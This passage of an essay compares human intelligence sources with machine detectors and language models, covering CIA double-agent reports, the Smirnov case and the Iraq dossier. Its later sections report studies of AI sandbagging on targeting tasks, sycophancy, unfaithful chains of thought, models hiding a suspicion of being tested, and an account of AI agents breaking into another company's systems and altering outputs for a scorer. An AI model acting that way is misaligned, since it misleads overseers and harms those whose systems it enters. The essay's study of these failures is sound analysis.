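CIA rules allowed officers to pass on reports from such sources if they clearly warned readers. This was reasonable, because the people running a controlled source have to include some true material to keep the CIA interested, and even their false material may reveal what they want Washington to believe. But readers often got no warning. John Deutch, then the CIA's director, said in his *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* of 31 October 1995 that the most troubling finding was the agency's failure to tell readers when it knew or suspected that Moscow controlled the sources of some of its most sensitive human reporting.

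Deutch gave no figures that day. He released them in December, after the CIA and the Senate had argued over how much to publish. The CIA had sent out 35 reports without properly disclosing that they came from double agents, and another 60 from sources it had some suspicions about. By Deutch's count, three of the 95 went to a president. Senator Arlen Specter, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had put the number at 11 a month earlier. Some of the suspect information arrived in top-secret "blue border" reports that officers delivered by hand, as Cornwell (1995) described in *Bogus reports to White House heap new shame on CIA*.

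Some officers who left out the warnings reportedly believed that they had already screened out the disinformation, and feared that a warning would make readers ignore valuable intelligence. Powers, in *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*, suggested a worse reason. If the reports had stopped, the White House would have asked what had happened, and the CIA would have had to admit that it had lost its best Soviet agents and did not know why. Powers conceded that investigators could not have proved this in court, and three former directors denied knowing that Moscow controlled the sources. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in January 1997 that the CIA had suspected some sources as early as 1986 and appeared to have done little to check whether they were telling the truth.

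On either account, the officers who wrote the source descriptors had interests of their own and were part of the problem. An analyst who asked only what the agent wanted would have missed this.

The harm is hard to measure. Specter thought the reports might have cost the Pentagon billions of dollars in unnecessary weapons, while intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy weapons solely on the word of a Russian spy. Deutch told Congress that the tainted material "had a substantial role in shaping the debate", according to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996), but he put its effect on particular weapons programmes between negligible and marginal. Preliminary studies by the State and Defense departments found that it had not significantly affected any decision on policy, doctrine or budgets. These findings are compatible, because an inflated picture of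 Soviet strength could have influenced many discussions without deciding any of them.

A service can know that the other side controls a source and still not know which way to correct the reports. One theory of the KGB's deception was that it exaggerated Soviet strength to push the United States into wasteful spending. Powers doubted this because the American military build-up had helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union, so encouraging more of it would have been self-defeating. He thought the KGB might instead have been working against its own leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to slow the arms race.

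Deutch set up an independent review of sensitive human reporting under the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates. He also involved analysts and counterintelligence officers in validation from the start of each case, and changed a system that had rewarded officers for the number of agents they recruited. An officer whose promotion depends on recruiting more agents has a reason not to examine a doubtful one closely.

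### An informant with a good record

Alexander Smirnov had been an FBI informant for about ten years when, in 2020, he accused Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, of taking bribes. He told his handler that Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, had paid $5 million each to Biden and his son Hunter, who had sat on its board. According to his February 2024 indictment, Smirnov's dealings with Burisma were routine business and began only in 2017, after Biden had left the vice presidency. Prosecutors alleged that Smirnov turned these dealings into a bribery story after he began expressing bias against Biden to his handler.

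The FBI examined the claim and recommended closing the case after a few months, as The Kyiv Independent recounts in *Ex-FBI informant accused of lying about Biden family's ties to Ukrainian business*. But in 2023 Republicans in Congress took up the claim in the hope of impeaching Biden, and they cited the informant's long record with the FBI as a reason to believe him. He had built that record on other subjects, where he had less reason to lie, so it was weak evidence that he was telling the truth about a politician he disliked. Similarly, the clerk's accurate reports on transport are weak evidence that the clerk's reports on warheads are true.

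According to Goudsward, in *Alexander Smirnov*, Smirnov pleaded guilty in December 2024 to causing the creation of a false record and admitted tax evasion. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison the following month. The Justice Department, by then under President Trump, asked for his release during his appeal, but the judge refused, as TribLIVE reported in *Ex-FBI informant who made up bribery story about the Bidens*. The department now supports his attempt to withdraw the guilty plea, and Corn (2026), in *Why Is Trump's DOJ Still Helping the Russian-Linked Liar Who Smeared Biden?*, wrote on 1 September that prosecutors would argue for this before a federal court in Pasadena on 17 September. The appeal depends on whether the judge honoured the plea deal's term on credit for time spent in detention, so Smirnov could win it without showing that his story was true.

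Smirnov's motive is also in dispute. Prosecutors pointed to personal hostility toward Biden. Corn, a long-standing critic of Trump, suspects that Russian intelligence was involved, because Smirnov acknowledged ties to it and told the FBI in 2023 that Russians had secretly recorded Hunter Biden. No public investigation has settled the matter. If Smirnov was merely hostile to Biden, the FBI could discount what he said about the family and keep much of the rest, but if Russia was directing him, the FBI would have to reconsider everything he had supplied.

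### How a classifier goes wrong without wanting anything

The launcher detector has no motive comparable to Smirnov's dislike of Biden. It turns the pixels of an image into boxes and scores, and nothing in that calculation represents the army, the minister or what will happen after the detection. Given the same image and settings, version 3.2 gives the same result in a crisis as at any other time. It cannot be accurate for three years in order to deceive someone in the fourth. Defenders of parity are right to count this as an advantage over a human source.

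But the detector's errors can be as consistently biased as a paid informant's, because of its training images, their labels or the objective the developer set.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from different American hospitals. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from another. The networks could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly, and in this collection the hospital alone was a good guide to who had pneumonia, though nobody had meant the networks to use it as a clue. In three of five comparisons, they did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals whose images they had not been trained on.

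The interests of the people who label training data can affect a model that has no interests of its own. Suppose a contractor pays labelers for each image they finish. They will draw boxes around the obvious launchers and skip the ones half hidden under branches, which take longer to find. The detector then learns to treat half-hidden launchers as background, and it will miss them in the field for as long as the agency uses it. If the contractor pays for each box instead, labelers have a reason to box doubtful shapes, and the detector will raise more false alarms.

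The training objective, which is the rule for scoring the model's mistakes during training, can also bias the results. Suppose the developer sets a penalty of nine points for a missed launcher and one point for a false mark. If a patch of forest has a 15 percent chance of containing a launcher, the average penalty is 1.35 points for leaving it unmarked (0.15 × 9) and 0.85 points for marking it, so training pushes the model towards marking it. The break-even point is a 10 percent chance, where both choices have an average penalty of 0.9 points. Because the developer decided that misses were worse, a detector trained this way will mark many places that probably have no launcher.

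Someone who knows these choices can predict a detector's errors much as a handler predicts an agent's. The predictions should also be steadier, because a detector's objective doesn't change under financial pressure, as an agent's can. Tampering is the exception, since someone who secretly altered the training data could make a detector fail on chosen occasions, though the intention would be that person's and not the model's.

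### The people who build and sell models

Developers and vendors do have motives. A company that sells a detector wants the agency to buy it, and accreditation can help the company win contracts. The company can make its product look better than it is without falsifying any results.

Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a detector, each of which finds 90 percent of launchers in the long run. It tries them on 100 images that each show one launcher and submits the version that does best. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will find about 95 launchers on average, with the extra five due to luck. The company can truthfully report that its detector found 95 of 100, but the agency should expect 90. Testing the chosen version again on images the company has never seen would correct the overestimate.

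A company also decides what goes into its model card. It has a reason to lead with the overall hit rate and put the poor results at wooded sites in an appendix, just as the CIA's officers had a reason to leave out the warning that Moscow might control a source. Analysts who ask about the motive behind a machine detection should therefore ask who chose the test images, who wrote the description, and what that person stood to gain. The answers may be more useful than anything they could learn by asking about the model's own motives.

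### When a language model writes up the detection

An agency might pass the detector's box and score to a language model, together with the image and earlier reports on Varn, and ask for a paragraph on what they mean. The analyst would then read something like "The detection is consistent with recent reporting and probably shows a missile launcher." The launcher detector's test results do not cover that sentence, because a different system wrote it.

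Training on human ratings that favour agreeable answers makes language models prone to sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what users already think. O'Neil and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found sycophancy to be widespread across eleven leading models. The study compared models' answers to people seeking personal advice with answers from other people. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In experiments, participants who got agreeable answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the agreeable answers as better.

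The study looked at quarrels with friends and did not test intelligence analysis, but the same tendency would matter at Varn. Suppose that, when the analyst asks a neutral question, the language model supports 90 percent of the detector's correct marks and 30 percent of its false ones. Its support then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the analyst mentions expecting launchers, the model might support 95 percent of correct marks and 60 percent of false ones, and the ratio would fall to about 1.6. The model's paragraph might read the same in both cases. If the analyst had read the clerk's report and mentioned it in the question, some of the apparent confirmation would be the clerk's own claim repeated.

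Asking another language model may not help much. O'Neil and colleagues cite research at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in which different models' outputs converged, which the researchers called an "artificial hivemind". They also cite 2025 research in which users who knew a lot about AI were not significantly less likely to accept its output uncritically. An agency could reduce the problem by withholding the analyst's expectations from the model, as a careful handler avoids leading questions with a source.

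Handlers also worry about an agent who appears to cooperate while holding back. A language model's work could similarly vary with the purpose of the task. Developers train many language models to refuse requests that could help someone cause serious harm, and this training might also affect how a model performs the tasks it accepts.

Finding missile launchers can lead to an air strike. A model told that the purpose was targeting might examine an image less thoroughly, or call fairly strong evidence inconclusive. If the accreditors had told it that the same images were for an arms-control monitoring exercise, it could have passed their tests and still performed worse for an analyst choosing targets. Smirnov's record had a similar weakness, since it came from cases in which he had less at stake.

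The agency can test for this. It could give the system several hundred images twice, changing only the stated purpose from monitoring to targeting, and count how often the conclusion changes. It could do the same with the analyst's stated expectations. The analyst should also receive the detector's original box and score with the write-up, so that they can see both even if the write-up is slanted. The agency could also ask the model why it reached its conclusion, though this depends on whether a model's account of itself can be believed.

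### Whether "motive" is the right word

One view is that applying the word "motive" to software only misleads people. A sycophantic model gives agreeable answers because training rewarded them. This explanation doesn't require the model to want to please anybody, just as explaining why a detector marks too many trees doesn't require it to want anything. The word may also encourage an analyst to look for human feelings, such as greed or resentment, and to relax after finding none.

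The opposing view, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett did much to develop, is that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For example, people predict a chess program's moves better when they assume it wants to protect its queen. By that standard, we could reasonably attribute a motive to a language model that searched images less carefully for targeting than for monitoring and did not disclose this. A handler would infer a motive if a human agent behaved the same way.

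Even then the case would not be conclusive, because training that happened to reward giving up on certain kinds of task might produce the same pattern. Human motives also differ in practice, because a handler can pay the clerk more or promise to get her out of the country, and can often predict how she will respond. Developers change a model by retraining it, and the side effects are harder to foresee.

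The word "motive" isn't needed for a launcher detector, where "error pattern" is accurate, or for sycophancy, where "tendency" is enough. It would be a reasonable working term if a model quietly did worse work for some purposes than for others, provided nobody takes it to settle whether the model has feelings. An analyst needs to know whether the output changes with its purpose or its reader, and the paired tests can measure that whichever term is used. In the descriptor for version 3.2, the entry for truthfulness was "not applicable". For a language model's write-up, an agency might replace that with: "In 400 paired tests, the conclusion changed in 9 percent of cases when the stated purpose changed from monitoring to targeting, and in 14 percent when the user mentioned expecting a launcher."

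## Questioning the source after the report

The clerk's report described her contact as having "direct knowledge of the movement". That could mean the contact watched two launchers leave for Varn, or only handled the paperwork. To find out which, an analyst can send a question back to the clerk, a kind of questioning that intelligence officers call debriefing. The analyst can also follow up on the detector's mark by having the agency run the model on other or altered images, and can ask a language model for the reasons behind its write-up. The parity argument is somewhat stronger if these follow-ups are as useful as a debriefing.

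### Sending a question to an agent

The analyst can question the clerk only through the reports officer, who sends the question to the handler, who asks it at the next meeting. During the Cold War, Dunleigh's *Spy at Your Service, Sir* explained to analysts how to get good answers this way. At the CIA, Dunleigh turned analysts' questions into tasks for clandestine collectors. The worst questions asked for conclusions that analysts had to work out from all the evidence, such as whether the government of "Country X" would stay stable until the next election. "Is the army preparing to attack?" would be the same mistake at Varn, but the clerk might know the answer to "Has your office booked heavy tractors for Varn since 2 March?"

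Dunleigh also wanted analysts to include some background, because collectors know collection methods better than they know missiles. If launchers of this type always travel with a command vehicle, a handler who doesn't know that won't ask about one. The system can be quick when it has to be. During one crisis, Dunleigh got three questions from a busy analyst. One no longer mattered within hours, and the collectors answered the other two the next day.

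Under the US Army's manual for interrogators and debriefers, *FM 2-22.3* (2006), collectors begin with open questions and then ask "who else?" or "what else?" until the source has nothing to add. If the information is second-hand, they record the person or document it came from, that person's organisation, and when and how the source got it. The service can then check these details. For example, if the clerk dates the lunch to 3 March but the service knows she was on leave that day, the handler has to resolve the discrepancy. Collectors also report negative answers, so that a reader can tell whether the source answered no or was never asked.

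A handler can ask a source about the same thing again weeks later, in different words. An honest source will usually word the answer differently, but one who repeats the story word for word may have memorised it.

Suppose the analyst sends four questions about the launchers.

| The analyst's question | What the service finds out | What the analyst receives | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
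| Did the contact see the launchers leave? | The friend signed the order but works in another building | "The contact knew of the movement from documents and did not see it" | Better evidence of an order than of an arrival |
| When did the source hear of it? | At lunch on 3 March | "The source heard within days of the movement" | Slightly stronger, as the story had little time to change |
| How long will the launchers stay? | The order runs to the end of June | "The army planned a stay of some months" | Still useful in May |
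| Could a later order have moved them? | The clerk does not know | "The source cannot rule out later orders" | Weaker with each week that passes |

The reports officer can answer the first two questions from the handler's notes within a day or so. If the clerk and her handler meet every two months, the other questions have to wait until early May. None of the answers in the third column identifies anybody.

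The first answer matters most. Suppose the analyst had taken the contact for an eyewitness and put the chance of launchers at Varn at 50 percent. The report now supports only the claim that the army ordered them there. If the analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it did, and the army carries out 80 percent of such orders, the chance that the launchers went is 40 percent (assuming they move only when ordered). If the friend had mentioned that the tractors came back empty, the chance would have gone up instead.

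Under the Army manual, analysts can help with questioning in ways that range from giving advice beforehand to asking most of the questions after some training. The more they take part, the better the technical detail usually is, but the collector loses rapport with the source and finds it harder to judge whether the source is truthful. An analyst who met a compartmented source would learn the source's identity, so in those cases analysts can normally only give advice.

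### Where debriefing fails

*FM 2-22.3* says human reporting can be more reliable than other kinds, partly because a collector can go back to the source, which is not always possible with an intercepted message. The manual was written for collectors of human intelligence, which is some reason to expect it to praise their work, but the point is fair as long as the source can still be reached. After SIS lost contact with the source of its merged report on Iraq, it could no longer check the report by questioning the source.

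A foreign service may also block further questioning, as Germany did when it refused the Americans access to Curveball. Even a helpful ally will have its own officers ask the questions in their own words, and will choose which answers to pass back.

Poor questions can also weaken a report as evidence. The manual warns against leading questions, which invite a yes or no, because frightened or paid sources tend to give the answer they think the collector wants. Suppose the handler asks the clerk where the launchers went. She names Varn 80 percent of the time if they went there and 5 percent if they didn't, a likelihood ratio of 16. If the handler instead asks "Was it Varn?", she says yes 95 percent of the time if it was and 40 percent if it wasn't, and the ratio drops to about 2.4. If the chance that the launchers went to Varn was 10 percent beforehand, it rises to 64 percent when she names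 Varn in answer to the open question, but only to 21 percent when she says yes to the leading one. The written report may read "source stated that the launchers went to Varn" in both cases. The manual does allow leading questions for confirming a location on a map, so a handler could ask this one without breaking any rule.

The clerk also can't answer every question from memory. To find out how long the launchers will stay, she may have to go back to her friend, who may begin to wonder why she is asking about launchers again, so a careful handler won't pass on all of the analyst's questions.

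### Putting questions to the launcher detector

Running the same image through the detector again is useless because version 3.2 gives the same box and score every time, whether it is right or wrong. Testers have to change the image instead. The results below are invented.

The simplest test is to run the model on another picture of the same place. Suppose the agency has a clear image of the depot from 20 February, ten days before the departure the clerk reported. If the model marks the same spot in that image, the cause was probably there before the launchers left their base, and could be a shed or a permanent gap in the trees. If the model does not mark the spot, something changed between the two dates. The change could be a launcher, a new stack of timber or a different angle of sunlight.

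The developer can next cover parts of the March image and see how the score changes. Covering the depot fence lowers it from 0.87 to 0.85, so the mark depends little on the military surroundings, and the analyst has less reason to worry about counting them twice. Covering a dark strip about 12 metres long between two rows of trees lowers it to 0.31. The high score evidently depended on the strip, though the test can't show what the model identified it as. A grey rectangle used as a cover could itself change the score, because the training images contain nothing like a grey rectangle in a forest. The developer should therefore fill the gap with neighbouring treetops, and should cover other strips of the same size for comparison.

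Changing a single feature comes closer to identifying what caused the score. The strip has a straight, sharp shadow along one side. When the developer blurs only that edge, the score falls to 0.42. In this image, then, the model depends on the shadow's straight edge, which both a launcher and a row of felled trunks can produce.

This lets the agency run a better test. It collects 200 images of woods that contain straight shadows but no launchers, and the model marks 70 of them, a false-alarm rate of 35 percent. If the model still finds 60 percent of launchers in such places, as it did at the wooded sites in the original test, the likelihood ratio of a mark is about 1.7, compared with 6 for woods in general. A mark then raises a 10 percent chance of a launcher to 16 percent instead of 40. The shadow is itself some evidence of a launcher, but the analyst can see it without the model.

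A few days of tests can change the weight of a detection about as much as a debriefing changes the weight of a report, without anyone first having to explain the detection. But the tests depend on someone thinking of the right feature to alter, which in this case was shadows. If the model had responded to a faint texture that no person would notice, the developer could have altered a hundred features without finding it.

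The developer can also look for training images that the network treats as similar. As it processes an image, the network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the developer searches for the training patches whose lists are closest to the one from Varn. If 13 of the nearest 20 show launchers under nets and seven show logging trucks boxed by mistake, the agency has found a labelling error worth fixing. If no training patch is close, the patch from Varn is unlike anything the model was trained on, and the analyst should give the score little weight. Similarity doesn't prove that the logging trucks caused the mark, though. To test that, the developer would have to correct their labels, retrain the model and run it again.

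### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel according to how much it contributed to the result. Many people would start with one because most methods need only one or two passes through the network, while masking needs hundreds, and the picture is easy to put in a briefing. At Varn it might show the dark strip in red. But a heat map can look like an explanation even when it isn't one.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for these maps. They took trained image networks and replaced the learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing learned remained. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in these tests. Some methods passed, including a simple one that measures how sensitive the result is to each pixel. Others, such as guided backpropagation, still produced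 nearly the same maps, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. People who saw a crisp outline of a bird had naturally assumed that the network was relying on the bird, but the outline was weak evidence of that.

The problem extends beyond heat maps. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point to similar failures across methods for explaining networks, including some that test causes by intervening in the network. These methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an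 explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

An agency could do a simple version of this for Varn by making the same heat map with an untrained copy of the detector. If the strip is still red, the map is responding to a dark line in the picture and doesn't show what the detector learned. If the red disappears, the map has passed one test, but the agency should still check it by masking before anyone relies on it.

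In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on reading networks directly. Much of their pessimism came from an early image network called InceptionV1. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and hardly any neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to people. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. With ordinary design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret.

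Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for detectors, fewer detections will be unexplained in the strict sense, and an agency could reasonably prefer a design whose neurons people can read. But even if analysts knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to trace how thousands of them combined to give 0.87 at Varn. The trace might show only that the detector responded to a "straight dark edge near trees", which the blurring test already found.

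### Looking at the image itself

Analysts have an advantage over handlers because they can go back to the satellite image that the detector marked. A handler who asks the clerk about the lunch can learn only what she remembers and chooses to tell. Ten analysts can examine the image separately without changing it. They can ignore the detector's mark and measure the strip, compare it with known launchers, check for tyre tracks leading in, and look at last year's image. If they find a launcher, they can report it on their own authority.

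This is a strong reason to act on machine detections, but it supports acting on what people can see for themselves. It is weaker in several common cases.

The object may be too small or too well hidden for a person to recognise. At half-metre resolution, a 12-metre vehicle is 24 pixels long, and branches may cover most of those. A model may also recognise a particular radar from tiny irregularities in its pulses, which people can plot but not judge by eye. Other models find patterns across thousands of records, such as six months of fuel deliveries, phone use and road traffic. Each record looks ordinary, so there is no single thing to inspect.

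An agency with millions of detections a day can also inspect only a few of them. An analyst who does inspect one, and sees a dark smudge inside a red rectangle labelled "missile launcher", may see a launcher where they would have seen none in an unmarked image, even if none is there. The agency can guard against this by giving a second analyst the unmarked image, along with several others of empty woods, and asking them to report anything of interest.

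Finally, a good decoy will fool the analyst and the detector alike. Inspection then adds confidence without adding much evidence.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

If a language model wrote up the detection, the analyst can ask it why it reached its conclusion. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text reads like careful reasoning, and researchers have tested whether it accurately describes what produced the answer.

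In the usual experiment, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, note its answer, and then ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its written reasoning. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 percent.

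*Lie to Me* (2026) reports the same kind of experiment on models from a range of developers, with higher rates. The models acknowledged the hints 69.7 percent of the time when a language model judged the transcripts, and 82.6 percent when a method based partly on text patterns did. Scoring the same experiment in two ways produced a gap of 13 points, so readers shouldn't rely on any single figure. The gap was largest for sycophancy hints, at 43 points. In every family, models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. An analyst who has mentioned expecting launchers has applied this kind of pressure, so the model may be less likely to acknowledge that influence.

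Which text the analyst reads also matters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged them in 97.8 percent of its traces and 5.3 percent of its answers. These figures are rough because they come from keyword matching, but the difference is too large to be explained by counting errors. An agency that stores only the final answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

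*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what these experiments prove. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no effect on it, so checking for mentions may mislead in both directions. The clerk might leave out that her handler's interest in Varn jogged her memory and still give a true account of the lunch. This is a good objection to treating every omission as a lie. Its experiments used small models, with about three to eight billion parameters, and hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option. Even if the paper is right, the analyst at Varn has the same difficulty, because the omitted influence may be the one that matters.

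Written reasoning may also be getting less useful as models get better at solving problems without it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

O'Neil and colleagues recommend questioning a source indirectly, for example by asking how a sceptic would object to a recommendation. This can reveal considerations the analyst had missed, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the reply is more text from the same model. They also warn that users may find they have been "leading the witness", getting answers shaped by their own prompts, and may then have to start again.

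### Translating a model's internal activity into words

Another approach is to examine the model's internal computation instead of its written output. At each step, a language model holds the information it is working with in long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn these lists into English.

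They start with two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds, so descriptions that carry more of the information do better. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains, this is a way round the lack of an answer key, because nobody knows in advance what an activation means. The score is

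fraction of variance explained = 1 − (rebuilding error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect copy. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the researchers had to check that separately.

One of their cases resembles the situation at Varn. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculating tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method of tracing influences inside the network gave the same result. The model was right in that case, but a language model that summarises a detector's output could likewise replace the detector's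 finding with its own impression of the image without saying so.

The researchers also edited the translations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the translation to a mouse, turned the edited text back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time. This is decent evidence that the translation had picked out something the model was using, but it is far from a full account because the edit often failed.

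The system also invents a good deal in its descriptions. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were true more often than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm anything important by other means, much as a handler would treat a talkative source with a poor memory. Their accuracy checks also covered only claims about the text the model had read, which can be compared with the text itself. There is no such record for checking claims about what the model "believed".

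The method is most useful for finding what a model holds internally but doesn't write down. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, the translations indicated that the model suspected it was being tested in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never voiced the suspicion. The rate in ordinary use was 4 percent, which the researchers attributed to noise. An agency worried that a model behaves differently when tested could use these translations alongside the paired tests of stated purpose.

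In December 2026 Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand fully how networks work, but now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect activations directly, because written reasoning may reveal less in future. It also investigates incidents in which models misbehaved, where much can depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two leading groups no longer put complete explanations first, so an agency shouldn't plan on having them soon.

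None of this helps directly with version 3.2. The translation method needs a model that can write, because both halves start as copies of that model. The launcher detector produces only boxes and scores.

### What the answers are good for

Repeated questioning can tire or offend a human source or get them arrested, but a model carries none of these risks. The agency can run ten thousand altered images of Varn overnight, whereas the clerk risks her life for half a dozen conversations a year. However, the agency needs access to the model to do this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent days at OpenAI working out what had happened. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that they could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers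 couldn't either. They had about 1,300 transcripts to work from. METR found that the agents had made small alterations to roughly 7 percent of those it evaluated because they believed a scorer would read them. An agency that uses a vendor's model over a network could also lose the ability to question it if the vendor withdraws it, so it should keep a working copy of any version whose detections it has relied on.

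The agency can learn a lot about the model's behaviour by testing its copy, and other people can repeat the tests. It might find that the score falls when the shadow blurs, or that the write-up changes when the analyst mentions launchers. The model's reasons are harder to establish. A heat map may only trace edges, a chain of thought may leave out the hint that decided the answer, and a translated activation may get the theme right but the details wrong.

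The clerk may also be unreliable about why she trusts her friend or why she spies. But her handler mostly asks how the news reached her, and the service can check the person, the document and the date she names. A second agent could even report that the tractors came back empty.

Tests of the detector never give the agency leads beyond the image in this way. Once the agency knows that a straight shadow produced the mark, it still has to find out what cast the shadow. To do that, it needs an image taken when the sun is lower, radar that penetrates leaves, or someone who has been in the wood.

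## Who may check a report, who answers for it, and how it is withdrawn

A forester who works near Varn could probably tell whether a launcher or a stack of logs cast the straight shadow, but the imagery agency can't show a forester its classified pictures. Secrecy rules limit which experts can check a report and affect who finds out when it is wrong. Official reviews of two disputed assessments, one on Iraq's weapons in 2002 and one on Russian interference in the 2016 American election, describe in unusual detail the harm this can do.

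### The report that Britain's experts did not see

In September 2002 the British government was preparing a public dossier making its case about Iraq's weapons. On 11 September SIS issued a report from "a new source on trial", which claimed that Iraq had accelerated its production of chemical and biological agents and built more facilities to make them. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) found that SIS was not in touch with the person it believed had access to these programmes. An intermediary claimed to be passing on that person's information, but readers could not tell this from the report.

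SIS expected the case to produce much more, so it sent the report only to a few named senior officials. The next day, the SIS chief, Richard Dearlove, told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the source could be important but was still unproven.

Brian Jones ran the section on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons at the Defence Intelligence Staff, the Ministry of Defence's analysts. He objected that the intelligence he had seen did not support the certainty of the draft dossier. His superiors had read the restricted report and thought it justified that certainty. Jones and his staff were not allowed to read the report, so they could not challenge that judgment.

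The published dossier stated that Iraq had "continued to produce chemical and biological agents". According to the Inquiry, the restricted report gave the drafters the confidence to write this. One of them was John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees Britain's intelligence assessments. Later advice to ministers started from the dossier's judgments.

On 23 September SIS sent almost the same small group a second report, about nerve agents that Iraq had supposedly loaded into "linked hollow glass spheres". One reader pointed out that the description closely resembled a weapon in *The Rock*, a Hollywood thriller. The Inquiry found no evidence that SIS had passed the comment to the other original readers. Jones's staff would have been well placed to judge whether anyone would store nerve agent that way.

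The Butler Review accepted that SIS had good reason to protect a promising new source. SIS's own technical experts thought, after a first look, that the service should issue the report. But according to the Iraq Inquiry, Butler's committee thought the few people who could form an all-round technical judgment of the report were in Jones's section.

The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* quotes the committee's main findings. In paragraph 452 of its report, the committee concluded that it was wrong to keep an intelligence report so important to the dossier from experts who could have commented on its validity and credibility. The committee said that source protection should not stop the most expert analysts from seeing reports on technical matters. In paragraphs 576 and 577, it criticised senior managers in DIS and SIS for judging the intelligence report's significance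 themselves instead of arranging for the experts to see it. As a result, the dossier's assessment of Iraqi chemical weapons production was stronger than the intelligence justified, and SIS lost expert help in judging its own source. The committee had seen no evidence of an insuperable obstacle to showing the experts the report.

SIS officers later disagreed about how much harm the report had done. One told the Inquiry that the service had promoted it before fully validating it, partly out of wishful thinking, but said it had raised expectations without influencing assessments. That claim is hard to reconcile with how Jones's superiors used the report. Another officer blamed senior people for intervening directly in work normally done below them, which bypassed experts and may have silenced objections. A third defended Dearlove, who had to decide by himself whether Blair needed to know.

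### How SIS withdrew the report

By December 2002 some people in SIS doubted the intermediary. In mid-February 2003 the service learned that he had been lying to it for some time, and by early March it had given up hope of getting more material from him. It did not tell Blair's office, and the invasion began later that month.

The merged version of the two reports that SIS issued in April did not go to the senior people who had read the originals. It mentioned *The Rock*, but nothing in its source line indicated that SIS had known for weeks that the source was a liar.

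In June SIS finally met the man who was supposed to have supplied the information. He had worked on Iraq's chemical weapons before 1991 and had later helped to destroy them, but he denied providing any of the information. SIS concluded that the intermediary had been a fabricator from the start.

On 3 July an officer in the Requirements section wrote that SIS now had to withdraw the reports, but without causing "wide-spread scepticism about our CW [chemical weapons] reporting". The officer added that questions remained about how the story could have been so wrong, but that these did not concern the readers. Readers did have good reason to care, because another report might have the same fault. They would want to know, for instance, whether SIS had met the people behind its other reports.

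The formal notice followed on 29 July. The table draws on the Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, which records who received the notice, and on what ministers later told Parliament.

| Person or body | When they learned of the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee | 17 July 2003, when Dearlove told members the reports had already been withdrawn |
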